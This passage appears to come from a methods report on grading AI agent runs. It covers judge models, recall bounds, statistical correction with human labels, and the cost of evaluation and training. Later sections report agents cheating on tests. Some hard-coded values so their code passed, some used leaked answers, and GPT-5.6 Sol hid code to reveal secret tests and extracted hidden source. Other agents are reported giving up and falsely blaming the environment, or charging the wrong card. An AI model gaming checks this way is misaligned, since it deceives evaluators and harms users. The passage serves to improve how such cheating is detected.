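In their worked example, after the keyword search for refusals in hacking challenges failed, they used a judge with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples labelled by one of the researchers, the judge reached an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent refused and chose the correct category 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model produced these scores.

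The definition of an indirect refusal was incomplete despite the scanner's near-perfect score. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that gave up early and declared the challenge unsolvable or blamed the software environment. They added this behaviour to the definition and compared the scanner with the validation set again. Any score from that second comparison is likely to be too high, because the same runs had shaped the new definition. A team that changes its scanner like this should label some new runs for the final test.

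Dubois and colleagues validated about a quarter of their data, but they list the right sample size as an open question. For recall, the number of bad runs in the set matters more than the total. If a filter catches all m bad runs in a random test set, a team can be 95% confident that its true recall is at least

0.05^(1/m)

If a filter flags every bad run in a random set, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of bad runs it catches is 74% with 10 bad runs, 86% with 20 and 95% with 59. When 1% of runs are bad, people must read about 2,000 random runs to find 20 bad ones, which takes 667 hours at 20 minutes per run. Few teams have that much time, so they rely heavily on the runs that the filter flags.

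### A worked example with 10,000 runs

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 runs are bad. A filter with 80% recall flags 80 of them, and it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 good runs, which adds 495. Reading the 575 flagged runs takes about 192 hours at 20 minutes each. Only 14% of them are bad, but a reader finds a bad run about every 2.4 hours, compared with every 33 hours when reading at random.

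The other 9,425 runs include the 20 bad ones that the filter missed. Suppose the team spends another 100 hours reading 300 of these at random. The chance of finding none of the 20 is

(1 − 20 / 9,425)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

So the team is slightly more likely than not to finish 292 hours of reading without seeing a miss. For a 95% chance of seeing one, it would have to read about 1,400 unflagged runs, or about 1,300 after allowing for the limited size of the pool. That would take more than 430 hours, over twice as long as reading all the flagged runs.

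Finding no bad runs among 300 unflagged ones still limits how bad the filter can be. By the 3 / p approximation, the rate of bad runs among the unflagged is probably below 1%. In that case, the filter missed at most about 94 bad runs, and its recall is at least 80 / (80 + 94), or 46%. This lower bound is modest for 100 hours of reading, but the team would have no bound without that reading.

As with the *Counsel* data, reading only the flagged runs measures false alarms but not recall. If the pool contained 800 bad runs instead of 100, recall would be 10% instead of 80%, but readers would still find 80 bad runs among the 575 flagged.

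Even a validation set that includes unflagged runs can give a misleading estimate of recall. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, they will find about 14 bad runs among the flagged ones and have an 81% chance of finding none among the others. If they find none, a simple count would give a recall of 100%. The team has to take into account that each unflagged run it read stands for about 94 runs, while each flagged one stands for about 6.

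The table compares several ways to use reading hours on this pool. The looser filter catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. In the two-judge row, a better judge rereads the 575 flagged runs and keeps 90% of the bad runs among them and 20% of the false alarms. These rates are invented.

| Method | Runs read | Hours | Bad runs found | Hours per bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
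| Random picks | 575 | 192 | 6 | 33 |
| Filter | 575 | 192 | 80 | 2.4 |
| Looser filter | 2,075 | 692 | 95 | 7.3 |
| Filter, then a second judge | 171 | 57 | 72 | 0.8 |
| All runs | 10,000 | 3,333 | 100 | 33 |

Loosening the filter finds 15 more bad runs but takes 500 more hours, or about 33 hours for each. Reading the whole pool at random takes just as long per bad run, and reading only the runs that the original filter left unflagged takes about 157 hours per bad run. Whether the looser filter is worth the extra time depends on how much harm a missed run can do. A team collecting examples of common mistakes can stop at the first filter, but a team looking for dangerous actions may need the looser one.

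The second judge costs much less than the reading it saves. At $0.80 for a 200-step run, GPT-6 Sol can read the 575 flagged runs once for about $460 in input. This second pass saves 135 reader hours, worth about $6,700 at $50 an hour, but drops eight bad runs. Using Sol instead of GPT-6 Luna for the first pass over all 10,000 runs would cost about $7,600 more. Even if Sol halved the false alarms, it would save only about $4,100 in reading time, so it would have to find more of the bad runs to justify the extra cost.

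A reasonable plan for this pool is to have people read every hit from an exact text search and every run that both judges flag. They would also read a random sample of the runs that only the first judge flagged, to see what the second judge drops, and a random sample of the unflagged runs. If the filter gives scores, the team can take extra unflagged runs from just below its threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as it records the probability of selecting each one.

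In a first review with a new judge, it makes sense to spend about a third of the reading hours on unflagged runs, as in the example. That share can fall once the judge has proved reliable on the same kind of task, but it should rise again when the team changes the judge, the prompt or the agent. Readers should receive flagged and unflagged runs in one shuffled list, because someone who knows a run was not flagged will expect to find nothing and may read it less carefully.

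## Estimating a success rate from few human labels

Reading runs at random is a sound way to measure how often an agent succeeds, though a slow way to find rare faults. A precise estimate takes many readings. If an agent succeeds on 40% of its runs and people read 100 of them, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends almost 10 points to either side, and halving that margin takes four times as many readings.

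A judge can grade thousands of runs, which nearly removes this random error, but it adds a bias that grading more runs does not reduce. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web agent runs, 32% of which experts had marked as successful. The ordinary language-model judges found only 35–65% of the successful runs, and 77–89% of the runs they passed were successful. These figures imply estimated success rates between 13% and 27%. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, passed too many runs, which would give an estimate of 43%.

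Confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores can make a wrong estimate look more certain than it is. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, computed 95% intervals this way in 50 repetitions of an experiment, and none contained the true value.

### Correcting the judge

A team can have the judge grade many runs, then use human verdicts on a few of them to measure how far off the judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientific data such as protein measurements and satellite images. For an average, their method is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

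estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the judge's verdict on a run and y is the human verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first term is the judge's pass rate over N runs. The second term is the average of y − f over n separately drawn runs that both the human and the judge have graded.

Suppose the judge passes 2,000 of 5,000 runs, or 40%. People then read another 100 runs and overturn ten of the judge's verdicts, six passes and four fails. The average difference is (4 − 6) / 100, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 38%.

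The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. On average, the first term equals the judge's pass rate and the second equals the true success rate minus the judge's pass rate, so the judge's pass rate cancels when they are added. If the judge passes every run, the first term is 100% and the sum is the success rate among the runs that people read.

The two samples are separate, so their variances add:

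variance = s_f²/N + s_r²/n

where s_f² is the variance of the judge's verdicts and s_r² is the variance of the differences. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 40% and the judge is wrong on 10% of runs, half of them wrongly passed and half wrongly failed. The judge then passes 40% of runs, so s_f² is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The difference is 0 on 90% of runs, +1 on 5% and −1 on 5%, so s_r² is 0.10. With n = 100 and N = 5,000,

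variance = 0.24 / 5,000 + 0.10 / 100 = 0.001048

and the standard error is 3.2 points instead of 4.9. People working alone would need 0.24 / 0.001048, or about 229 readings, to do as well. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 100 readings, and judging another 5,000 runs would only lower it from 3.24 points to 3.20.

### What breaks the correction

People have to read a random sample of the runs. If they read only runs that the judge failed, their corrections can only raise the estimate. In the example, one in twelve of those runs was really a success, so the correction would be +8.3 points and the estimate would be 48%. If they read only runs that the judge passed, the estimate would be 27.5%.

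The picks need not be equally likely, as long as the team records each run's inclusion probability πᵢ. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a version of the estimator that weights each difference by 1/πᵢ. For a success rate, it is

estimate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)]

where Sᵢ is 1 if people read run i and 0 if they didn't. The people now read runs from the same pool that the judge graded. If some runs had no chance of selection, no weighting can correct the judge's errors on them.

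Unreliable human labels are harder to deal with, because the method treats them as correct. If readers wrongly mark 8% of successful runs as failures, the estimate for the 40% agent settles at about 37% however many runs they read.

Showing reviewers the judge's verdict is riskier still. If they accept it without much thought, as Yin and colleagues predict for reviewers paid by accuracy, the correction loses the differences between human and judge labels that it depends on. If a judge reports 19% for an agent whose true rate is 32%, and reviewers catch only half of its errors, the estimate comes out at about 25%. Fewer differences also shrink s_r², so the confidence interval narrows even though the estimate is less accurate.

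The team must also finalize the judge before using the labels to correct for the judge's errors. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even adjusting the prompt after looking at disagreements counts as tuning and makes the correction too small. The team therefore needs labels that it didn't use to choose or improve the judge.

Labels for one agent may not correct the judge's scores for another. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction on one model's answers and applied it to four others. It worked for three similar models, but for a model told to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were off by 0.31 on average. The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than people. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing each new system with 50 to 200 reference labels before reusing an old correction.

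The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a sound statistical test should report a difference only 5% of the time. In one case, a yes-or-no judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, but tests on its raw verdicts reported a false difference about 37% of the time.

Many teams already have the labels they need. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, reports that people who graded 100 sampled runs agreed with the judge on 95.7% of the criteria, and presents this as evidence that the judge is reliable. If such a sample is random and covers each agent, the same labels can also be used to correct the judge's scores without anyone reading more runs.

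### How much a judge is worth

The basic estimator can be less precise than ignoring the judge. When the judge's errors are balanced, s_r² equals its error rate. For an agent with a 40% success rate, the variance of the human verdicts is 0.24, so a judge that is wrong on more than 24% of runs makes the estimate less precise. For an agent with a 10% success rate, the variance is 0.09, so even a judge that is right 90% of the time makes the estimate less precise.

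*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (judge's mean over N runs) + mean of (y − λf) over n runs

This is the basic estimator at λ = 1, and it uses only the human labels at λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance and, with a suitable λ, at least as precise as human labels alone. For a yes-or-no judge with many verdicts, the best λ is the true success rate of the runs it passes minus that of the runs it fails. In the example these rates are 87.5% and 8.3%, so λ is 0.79.

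Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that the weighted estimate is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.63, so the 100 labels are worth 259 instead of 229. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4, where labels are worth about half as much again, and ignoring it if ρ² is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent. For the agent with a 10% success rate, ρ² is only 0.20 although the judge is still right on 90% of runs. A team that measures a very weak or very strong agent should therefore not rely on the judge's accuracy figure.

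Sorting the runs by the judge's verdict is simpler and can work just as well. In the example, people would read 40 of the runs the judge passed and 60 of those it failed, in proportion to the size of each group. The team then averages the success rates measured in the two groups, weighted by group size. The standard error is 3.0 points, the same as with the best λ, and there is no λ to fit.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used fully labelled datasets to test how well various methods could estimate the overall average from a quarter of the labels. Sorting items into ten groups by the judge's score greatly reduced the error. Without the groups, the mean squared error was nearly three times as high for some question-answering systems. Adding the best linear correction to the groups reduced the error by only another 1–5%. With few labels, ten groups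 can be too many, because some end up with only two labels each.

Sorting runs into several groups requires a score from the judge rather than a yes or no. Wang and Li tested whether keeping the judge's probabilities helps, using three models to judge social-science texts. After correction with human labels, the probabilities gave 3.4–20.8% less error than yes-or-no verdicts from the same answers. Without human labels, they were better in only five of nine comparisons. The study estimated regression coefficients rather than success rates, but asking a judge for a probability costs almost nothing extra.

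### Splitting the budget

Let c_j be the price of a judge verdict and c_h the price of a human one, including the judge's verdict on the same run. A dollar spent on judging reduces the variance by s_f² / (N²c_j), and a dollar spent on reading reduces it by s_r² / (n²c_h). At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the team could gain by moving money from one to the other. Setting them equal gives

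n/N = (s_r/s_f) × √(c_j/c_h)

Because of the square root, a team should still buy a fair number of human labels when they are expensive. If the price of a human label rises a hundredfold, the number of human labels per judge verdict falls only tenfold.

GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.82 per run in the tests by Wang and colleagues. At that price, judging the 5,000 runs in the example costs $4,100 and saves 129 readings. If a reading takes 20 minutes and reviewers earn $100 an hour, those readings are worth about $4,300, so the method barely breaks even. If a reading takes 12 hours, they are worth about $155,000.

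The method does so poorly at 20 minutes because 5,000 verdicts are too many. That is one reading per 50 judged runs, while the formula gives one per 10. At that ratio, the same total of roughly $7,500 would buy 177 readings and 1,774 verdicts and give a standard error of 2.6 points. Matching that with people alone would take about 343 readings, or $11,400.

The table gives the best split at several prices, for the same agent and judge accuracy. The last column compares the cost of each split with the cost of reaching the same precision using human labels alone.

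| Judge verdict | Human reading | Runs judged per run read | Cost compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.82 | $5 (3 min) | 4 | 21% more |
| $0.82 | $33 (20 min) | 10 | 34% less |
| $0.82 | $200 (2 h) | 24 | 49% less |
| $0.82 | $1,200 (12 h) | 59 | 55% less |
| $6 | $1,200 (12 h) | 22 | 48% less |
| $66 | $1,200 (12 h) | 7 | 19% less |

The last two rows are closer to PaperBench, where human readings are long and judging is expensive. The original judge cost $66 per submission, and the estimate for GPT-6 Luna with the same number of tokens is $6. At $66 each, 5,000 verdicts would cost $330,000, more than twice what the 129 readings are worth.

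With this judge, the method saves money if a human reading costs at least ten times as much as a judge verdict. At $0.82 per verdict, that is about $8, or five minutes of reading, so the method saves money on nearly all long agent runs. The size of the saving then depends mostly on the judge's accuracy. With the basic estimator, a judge this accurate could save at most 1 − 0.10/0.24, or 58%, even if it were free. A judge that was wrong on only 5% of runs could save up to 79%.

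These figures assume that the runs already exist. If the team has to produce them for the evaluation, it should add the price of a run to c_j, and people should read runs from the judged pool so that the team doesn't pay for separate ones. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of that pool for people to read:

p = √( (c_j/c_h) × e/(v − e) )

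where e is the average squared difference between judge and human, v is the variance of the human verdicts, and c_h now covers only the reading. At 20 minutes per reading, people should read 13% of the judged runs, and the saving rises from 34% to 41%. If each run also costs $5 to produce, they should read 35%, and the saving falls to 19%.

The break-even point is only approximate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out similar boundaries for multiple-choice tests and describes them as analytical guidance, partly because it does not fully model errors in the human labels. The break-even point hardly matters for a small pool, because reviewers can read every run instead of estimating the success rate. Reading 50 runs at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours.

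### Reading uncertain runs more often

So far, every run has had about the same chance of being read by a human. If the judge is much less reliable on some runs, people should read more of those. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues show that the best probability of choosing a run for human reading, capped at 1, is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that run.

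Suppose the judge is wrong on 2.5% of 4,000 easy runs and 40% of 1,000 hard ones, which is still 10% overall. The error rate is sixteen times as high on the hard runs, so each hard run should be four times as likely to be read. With 100 readings, people would read about 50 runs from each group, giving each easy run a 1.25% chance of being read and each hard run a 5% chance. The standard error falls from 3.2 points to 2.6, the same as from reading about 156 runs at random.

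The team has to know which runs are hard, and it usually relies on the judge's confidence to identify them. If the judge is confident but wrong, the method works badly. In the example, each labeled easy run stands for 80 runs, so one unexpected error among the labeled easy runs moves the estimate by 1.6 points.

Measured savings vary accordingly. In the 2025 study, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often one chatbot's answers beat another's. To reach a typical error of 5 points, active labelling needed about 40% of the budget required to label everything with the expensive grader. But that grader was a language model, and the team had set the sampling rule using data from other pairs of chatbots. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, active labelling was only slightly better than picking at random from the same pool.

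Liu and colleagues tested a related rule on 19 question-answering systems. It assigned more labels to the score groups where the judge's probabilities implied more uncertainty. Compared with labeling each group in proportion to its size, the rule lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems and raised it for 6. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave one group scores close to 1, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before applying the rule reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests.

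Having people label a small pilot sample to learn where the judge goes wrong improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. A more elaborate active method beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 systems but beat plain proportional reading for only 4. Proportional reading is the safer choice for a first evaluation. Active labelling makes more sense for a team that has already checked, on earlier runs of the same kind, that the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes.

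The hard runs also require the most effort from readers. Yin and colleagues therefore choose the runs and the rate of planted errors together, under a single budget. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between cost and error than either active labelling or planted errors alone.

People need to keep reading some runs however good the judge becomes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable rankings need continued human sampling, and describes the common compromise of combining a simple sampling rule with some uniform random picks. In the example above, a team could choose half of the 100 readings at random and half by uncertainty. The standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 2.6, but an unexpected error on an easy run would move the estimate by 1.2 points instead of 1.6.

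## How grading cost limits evaluation

Agent runs and grading usually come out of the same budget. If grading is expensive, a team can use fewer tasks, run each task fewer times, test fewer models or read the runs less closely, and each cut weakens the result in a different way.

### The PaperBench budget

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt at a paper by an agent built on o1 cost about $400 in model calls. The table adds the cost of grading each submission, which they estimate at $66 for the o3-mini judge and assume to be $1,200 for a human expert. The totals use 2025 prices.

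| Item | One run of each of 20 papers | Three runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Grading by the judge | $1,320 | $3,960 |
| Grading by people | $24,000 | $72,000 |
| Total with the judge | $9,320 | $27,960 |
| Total with people | $32,000 | $96,000 |

Grading takes 14% of the budget with the judge and 75% with people. Running every paper once and grading the runs with the judge costs $9,320, which would pay for fewer than six runs graded by people. Grading all 646 runs in the study would cost about $43,000 with the judge and $775,000 with people, who would need roughly 7,750 hours.

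These totals leave out the cost of each agent's graphics processor and of any experiments that needed OpenAI's models, for which each agent had $1,000 of credit. Grading with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $600 per submission for the same number of tokens, which is more than the o1 agent spent on its attempt.

Grading cost limits how often a team can check an agent's progress. To compare o1 with human participants, Starace and colleagues let it work for 36 hours and saved a copy of its work every hour, but graded only the copies from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. Grading those five copies cost $330 per run, and grading all 36 would have cost $2,376. The humans pulled ahead after about 24 hours, between the last two gradings. The 24-hour gap between those gradings probably did little harm because o1's score had mostly levelled off after the first hour, but an agent that improved in bursts would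 need more frequent grading.

The lighter Code-Dev version of the benchmark saves more money on agent runs than on grading. Starace and colleagues expect its runs to take half as long because the agent doesn't carry out the experiments. One run of each paper would then cost $4,000 for the agent and $200 for the judge, which together is less than half the cost of the full benchmark. However, Code-Dev scores correlate only weakly with full scores.

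Factors other than price can also limit evaluation. The team wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet too, but it couldn't finish the runs because of Anthropic's rate limits.

### Tasks, runs and judge calls

Three kinds of random variation affect a benchmark score. Some tasks are harder than others, an agent does better on some attempts than on others, and a judge may grade the same work differently each time. With T tasks, R runs of each task and J gradings of each run, the variance of the average score is

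variance = σ_t²/T + σ_r²/(T × R) + σ_j²/(T × R × J)

where σ_t is the standard deviation between tasks, σ_r between runs of the same task, and σ_j between gradings of the same run. Adding tasks reduces all three parts. Adding runs leaves the task part unchanged, and adding judge calls reduces only the judge part. The formula leaves out the judge's bias.

PaperBench's results show how large the first two parts can be. An agent built on o3-mini attempted one paper three times and scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.8%, 10.3% and 36.4% on another. Over all 20 papers, Claude's three sets of runs averaged 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6%, so a team that ran each paper once could have reported any of these. (Together they average 19.8%, slightly below the 21.0% that Starace and colleagues report for this agent.)

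Claude's 60 scores imply a standard deviation of about 8.0 points between papers and 6.6 points between attempts at the same paper. The 6.6 includes variation in the judge's grading, because each attempt was graded separately. Assuming the judge contributes 2 points, the runs themselves account for 6.3. The table uses these figures to compare several ways of spending more money. The first error column applies to the score on the papers in the test, and the second to the score the agent would get on other papers of the same kind.

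| Design | Cost | Standard error, same papers | Standard error, similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 papers, 1 run, 1 grading | $9,320 | 1.47 | 2.33 |
| 20 papers, 1 run, 3 gradings | $11,960 | 1.43 | 2.30 |
| 20 papers, 3 runs, 1 grading | $27,960 | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| 20 papers, 3 runs, 3 gradings | $35,880 | 0.82 | 1.98 |
| 40 papers, 1 run, 1 grading | $18,640 | 1.04 | 1.64 |

Grading every run three times costs $2,640 more and barely reduces the error. The same money would pay for a second run of five or six papers, which would help slightly more. In general, a second grading of every run is a better buy than extra runs only if

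σ_j² > (2g/a) × σ_r²

where g is the price of a grading and a is the price of an agent run. At PaperBench's prices, 2g/a is 0.33, so the judge's standard deviation would have to be at least 57% as large as that of the runs. In the example it is 32%. If people do the grading, 2g/a is 6, so a second reading is worthwhile only if graders vary much more than the agent does.

PaperBench has few tasks mainly because of the fixed cost of its rubrics. Each new paper needs a rubric that costs roughly $5,000, so doubling the benchmark by adding 20 papers would cost about $100,000. Adding papers looks like the best way to learn how the agent would do on other papers, but repeat runs are a cheaper way to improve the benchmark.

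The published standard error for Claude is 0.8 points, close to the 0.85 in the table, because Starace and colleagues calculated it from the differences between runs on the same papers. That is the right measure for comparing two agents that attempted the same papers, since much of the difference in difficulty between papers cancels out. Two agents as variable as Claude would need to differ by about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance with one run each, or by 2.4 points with three runs each.

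Wang and colleagues ran each agent only once on each of the 305 tasks in OSWorld-Pro. This is sensible, since a fixed number of runs is better spread over many tasks than used to repeat a few. But one run per task can't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. If an agent completes half of its tasks, the standard error of its score is 2.9 points, so gaps of a point or two between agents may be due to chance. Judging a second set of 305 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would have added only about $250, so the cost of running the agents was probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of judging the runs.

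### Cheap grading and unread runs

When a program can check the answers, grading costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money can go to running agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. A PaperBench run cost more than 200 times as much, not counting grading.

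Even so, the team had to cut back. It ran most combinations of model and benchmark only once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. It used a 50-task version of a 500-task software benchmark. It also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because it expected those runs to cost about $20,000, half the cost of everything else combined.

The team also couldn't read most of the runs. It had GPT-5 inspect 2,184 of them, about a tenth of the total, from four of the nine benchmarks. The model looked for violations of instructions, misuse of tools, recovery from errors, checking of results, obstacles in the software environment, and cheating. Reading these runs by hand would have taken about 730 hours at 20 minutes each.

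The inspection was probably cheap. The 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens in total, or about 115,000 each. If the inspected runs were typical, reading all 2,184 once would take about 250 million tokens and cost about $314 at GPT-5's price of $1.25 per million. Reading them separately for each of the six questions would cost about $1,900. Doing the same for every run would cost about $19,000, nearly half the price of the runs. These are likely overestimates, since the 2.5 billion tokens probably include text that the agents reread at each step.

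The agent that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads example conversations from a file that contained real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues threw out all of this agent's results after spending about $1,000 on its runs. Checking a few pilot runs against the test questions might have caught the fault before they paid for the rest.

The inspection also found eight cases in which web agents came across the benchmark's answers online, though some of these agents didn't use them. Other agents wrote invented values into code so that it would pass the tests. In the customer-service runs, some agents charged the wrong payment card. An agent that does this gets the same final score, zero, as one that gives up harmlessly.

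The environment contributed to many failures. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research, the inspection found an obstacle such as a crashed browser in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these failed runs would have succeeded without the obstacle. Finding out would have required restarting each run from the point of failure with the error removed, which was beyond their computing budget.

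People checked only 116 of the flagged runs, one question for each of three benchmarks, and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases the model missed, because the runs were too long and complex to search. The eight cases of leaked answers are therefore a minimum.

### Designing an evaluation that costs less to grade

Choosing tasks that are easy to grade also saves money. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could design cheap substitutes for 14 established benchmarks. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own model calls and $100 for trials to produce at least 100 questions with working graders. The researchers then ran each finished test on 13 models, with a limit of $120 for the whole set, and compared the results with those of the established benchmarks.

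The table shows how four of the tests divided their spending. The last column gives the share of model pairs that a test ranked in the same order as an established benchmark, averaged over the 14 established benchmarks.

| Designer | Questions | Tested models | Graders | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 107 | $8.63 | $0 | 75% |
| Fable 5.1 | 110 | $75.44 | $33.98 | 68% |
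| Opus 5 | 108 | $105.22 | $0.02 | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 118 | $100.00 | $18.02 | Incomplete |

Grok's test was the cheapest and produced the best ranking of the models. Its questions required short programs, numbers or brief notes in a set format, which a program could check. Nearly a third of the spending on Fable 5.1's test went to a judge model that graded 16 professional tasks against rubrics, at about 16 cents per answer. The budget for Fable 5's test ran out after it had produced 20 of the 39 required scores (three per model).

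Cheap tests can fail to distinguish between strong models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100% on the office-work part of Grok's test, so that part couldn't rank them. The same models scored between 71% and 82% on Fable 5.1's more expensive questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro also designed short questions with automatic checks, but the scores clustered near the top, and its test ordered only 64% of pairs correctly.

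Like many of the evaluations above, these comparisons are limited because each designer made only one attempt. A baseline of 120 public tasks, drawn at random with a quota for each source, ordered 68% of pairs correctly and beat half of the complete agent-designed tests. The best possible result was 91%, because the established benchmarks disagree with one another about some pairs. A team with little money may do nearly as well with a sample of existing tasks as with a new test.

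Results also vary less when a test has more questions. Zhang and colleagues took random subsets of three of the tests and measured how much the share of correctly ordered pairs varied between subsets. The standard deviation was about 4 points with 10 questions and a little over 2 with 60. If automatic checks replace a judge without making the questions too easy, the team can spend the savings on more questions.

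### When reading the runs decides the result

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on reading the runs. The testing organisation METR (2026) gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before its release, including its raw reasoning, and had to approve METR's post.

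GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A program that checks only the final answer would count such runs as successes.

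Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports the three estimates that METR got by scoring these attempts in different ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. Several of these were long, and without them the estimate depends heavily on extrapolation from shorter tasks.

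Counting the attempts as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. But any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as a success and pushed the estimate up. METR also believes that the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might see a different rate of cheating with the same model.

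Evaluators should spend their reading time on the runs where a single verdict can change the result most. In a test like METR's, those are the apparent successes on the longest tasks. In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 runs with 40 such successes, reading those 40 at 2 hours each would take 80 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for reading every run. Reading a random sample of 40 runs would take just as long but would include only one or two of these successes.

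The rule for scoring cheating doesn't always have much effect on the results. PaperBench gave a zero to the ten submissions that used forbidden websites. Six came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one from GPT-4o. Each of these models averaged 6% or less on the benchmark, so a different rule could hardly have changed the top of the ranking. Before paying for more review, a team should calculate its result under each plausible rule. If the result barely changes, the team doesn't need to settle every doubtful case.

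### Using a judge in place of a human trial

Some questions about AI are so expensive to study with people that an AI judge may be the only affordable option. One is how much AI speeds up people's work. The best way to measure this is a randomised trial in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. But METR, which ran such a trial in 2025, finds that these studies are getting more expensive as working without AI becomes more costly.

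As a cheaper alternative, METR collected 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, a coding agent, from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions in long sessions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 read the summary and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

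By this measure, people did the work between 1.5 and 13 times faster with AI, depending on the person. Reading the 5,305 records by hand would have taken about 1,770 hours at 20 minutes each, and METR probably wouldn't have done that for an exploratory study.

METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. People tend to use the agent on tasks where they expect it to help, including some they wouldn't otherwise have done. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The judge also seems to overestimate, giving longer times than people did in most of the cases METR checked, partly because it tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

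METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates, fewer than 1% of the records. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. By Arawjo's formula, a judge with that correlation would make 34 randomly chosen human labels as useful as about 108 for estimating the average on that scale. But the human figures are also estimates of how long the work would have taken, which people find hard to judge even when they did the work themselves.

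The method can show whether the gain is closer to 1, 10 or 100 times, which is how METR suggests reading the results, but it can't reliably distinguish a twofold gain from a threefold one. METR proposes testing the method against a randomised trial. One such trial could show how far to trust the judge's estimates on later records from similar work.

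## How grading cost limits training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt many tasks, grading every attempt, and changing the model to make the behavior in high-graded attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed model, often for hundreds of rounds.

An evaluation can rely on grades for a sample of runs, but training needs a grade for every attempt, because the model learns nothing from an ungraded one. Old grades also soon stop being useful, because the model's behavior changes a little each round. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent for 150 rounds of 128 attempts, or 19,200 runs. At 20 minutes per run, one person would need 43 hours to grade a single round, which took about 24 minutes to run on one graphics processor. More than a hundred people would have to grade at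 once to keep up, so in practice people can only check an automated grader.

### One grade per run or one per step

A widely used training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the grades. The learning signal for attempt i is

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

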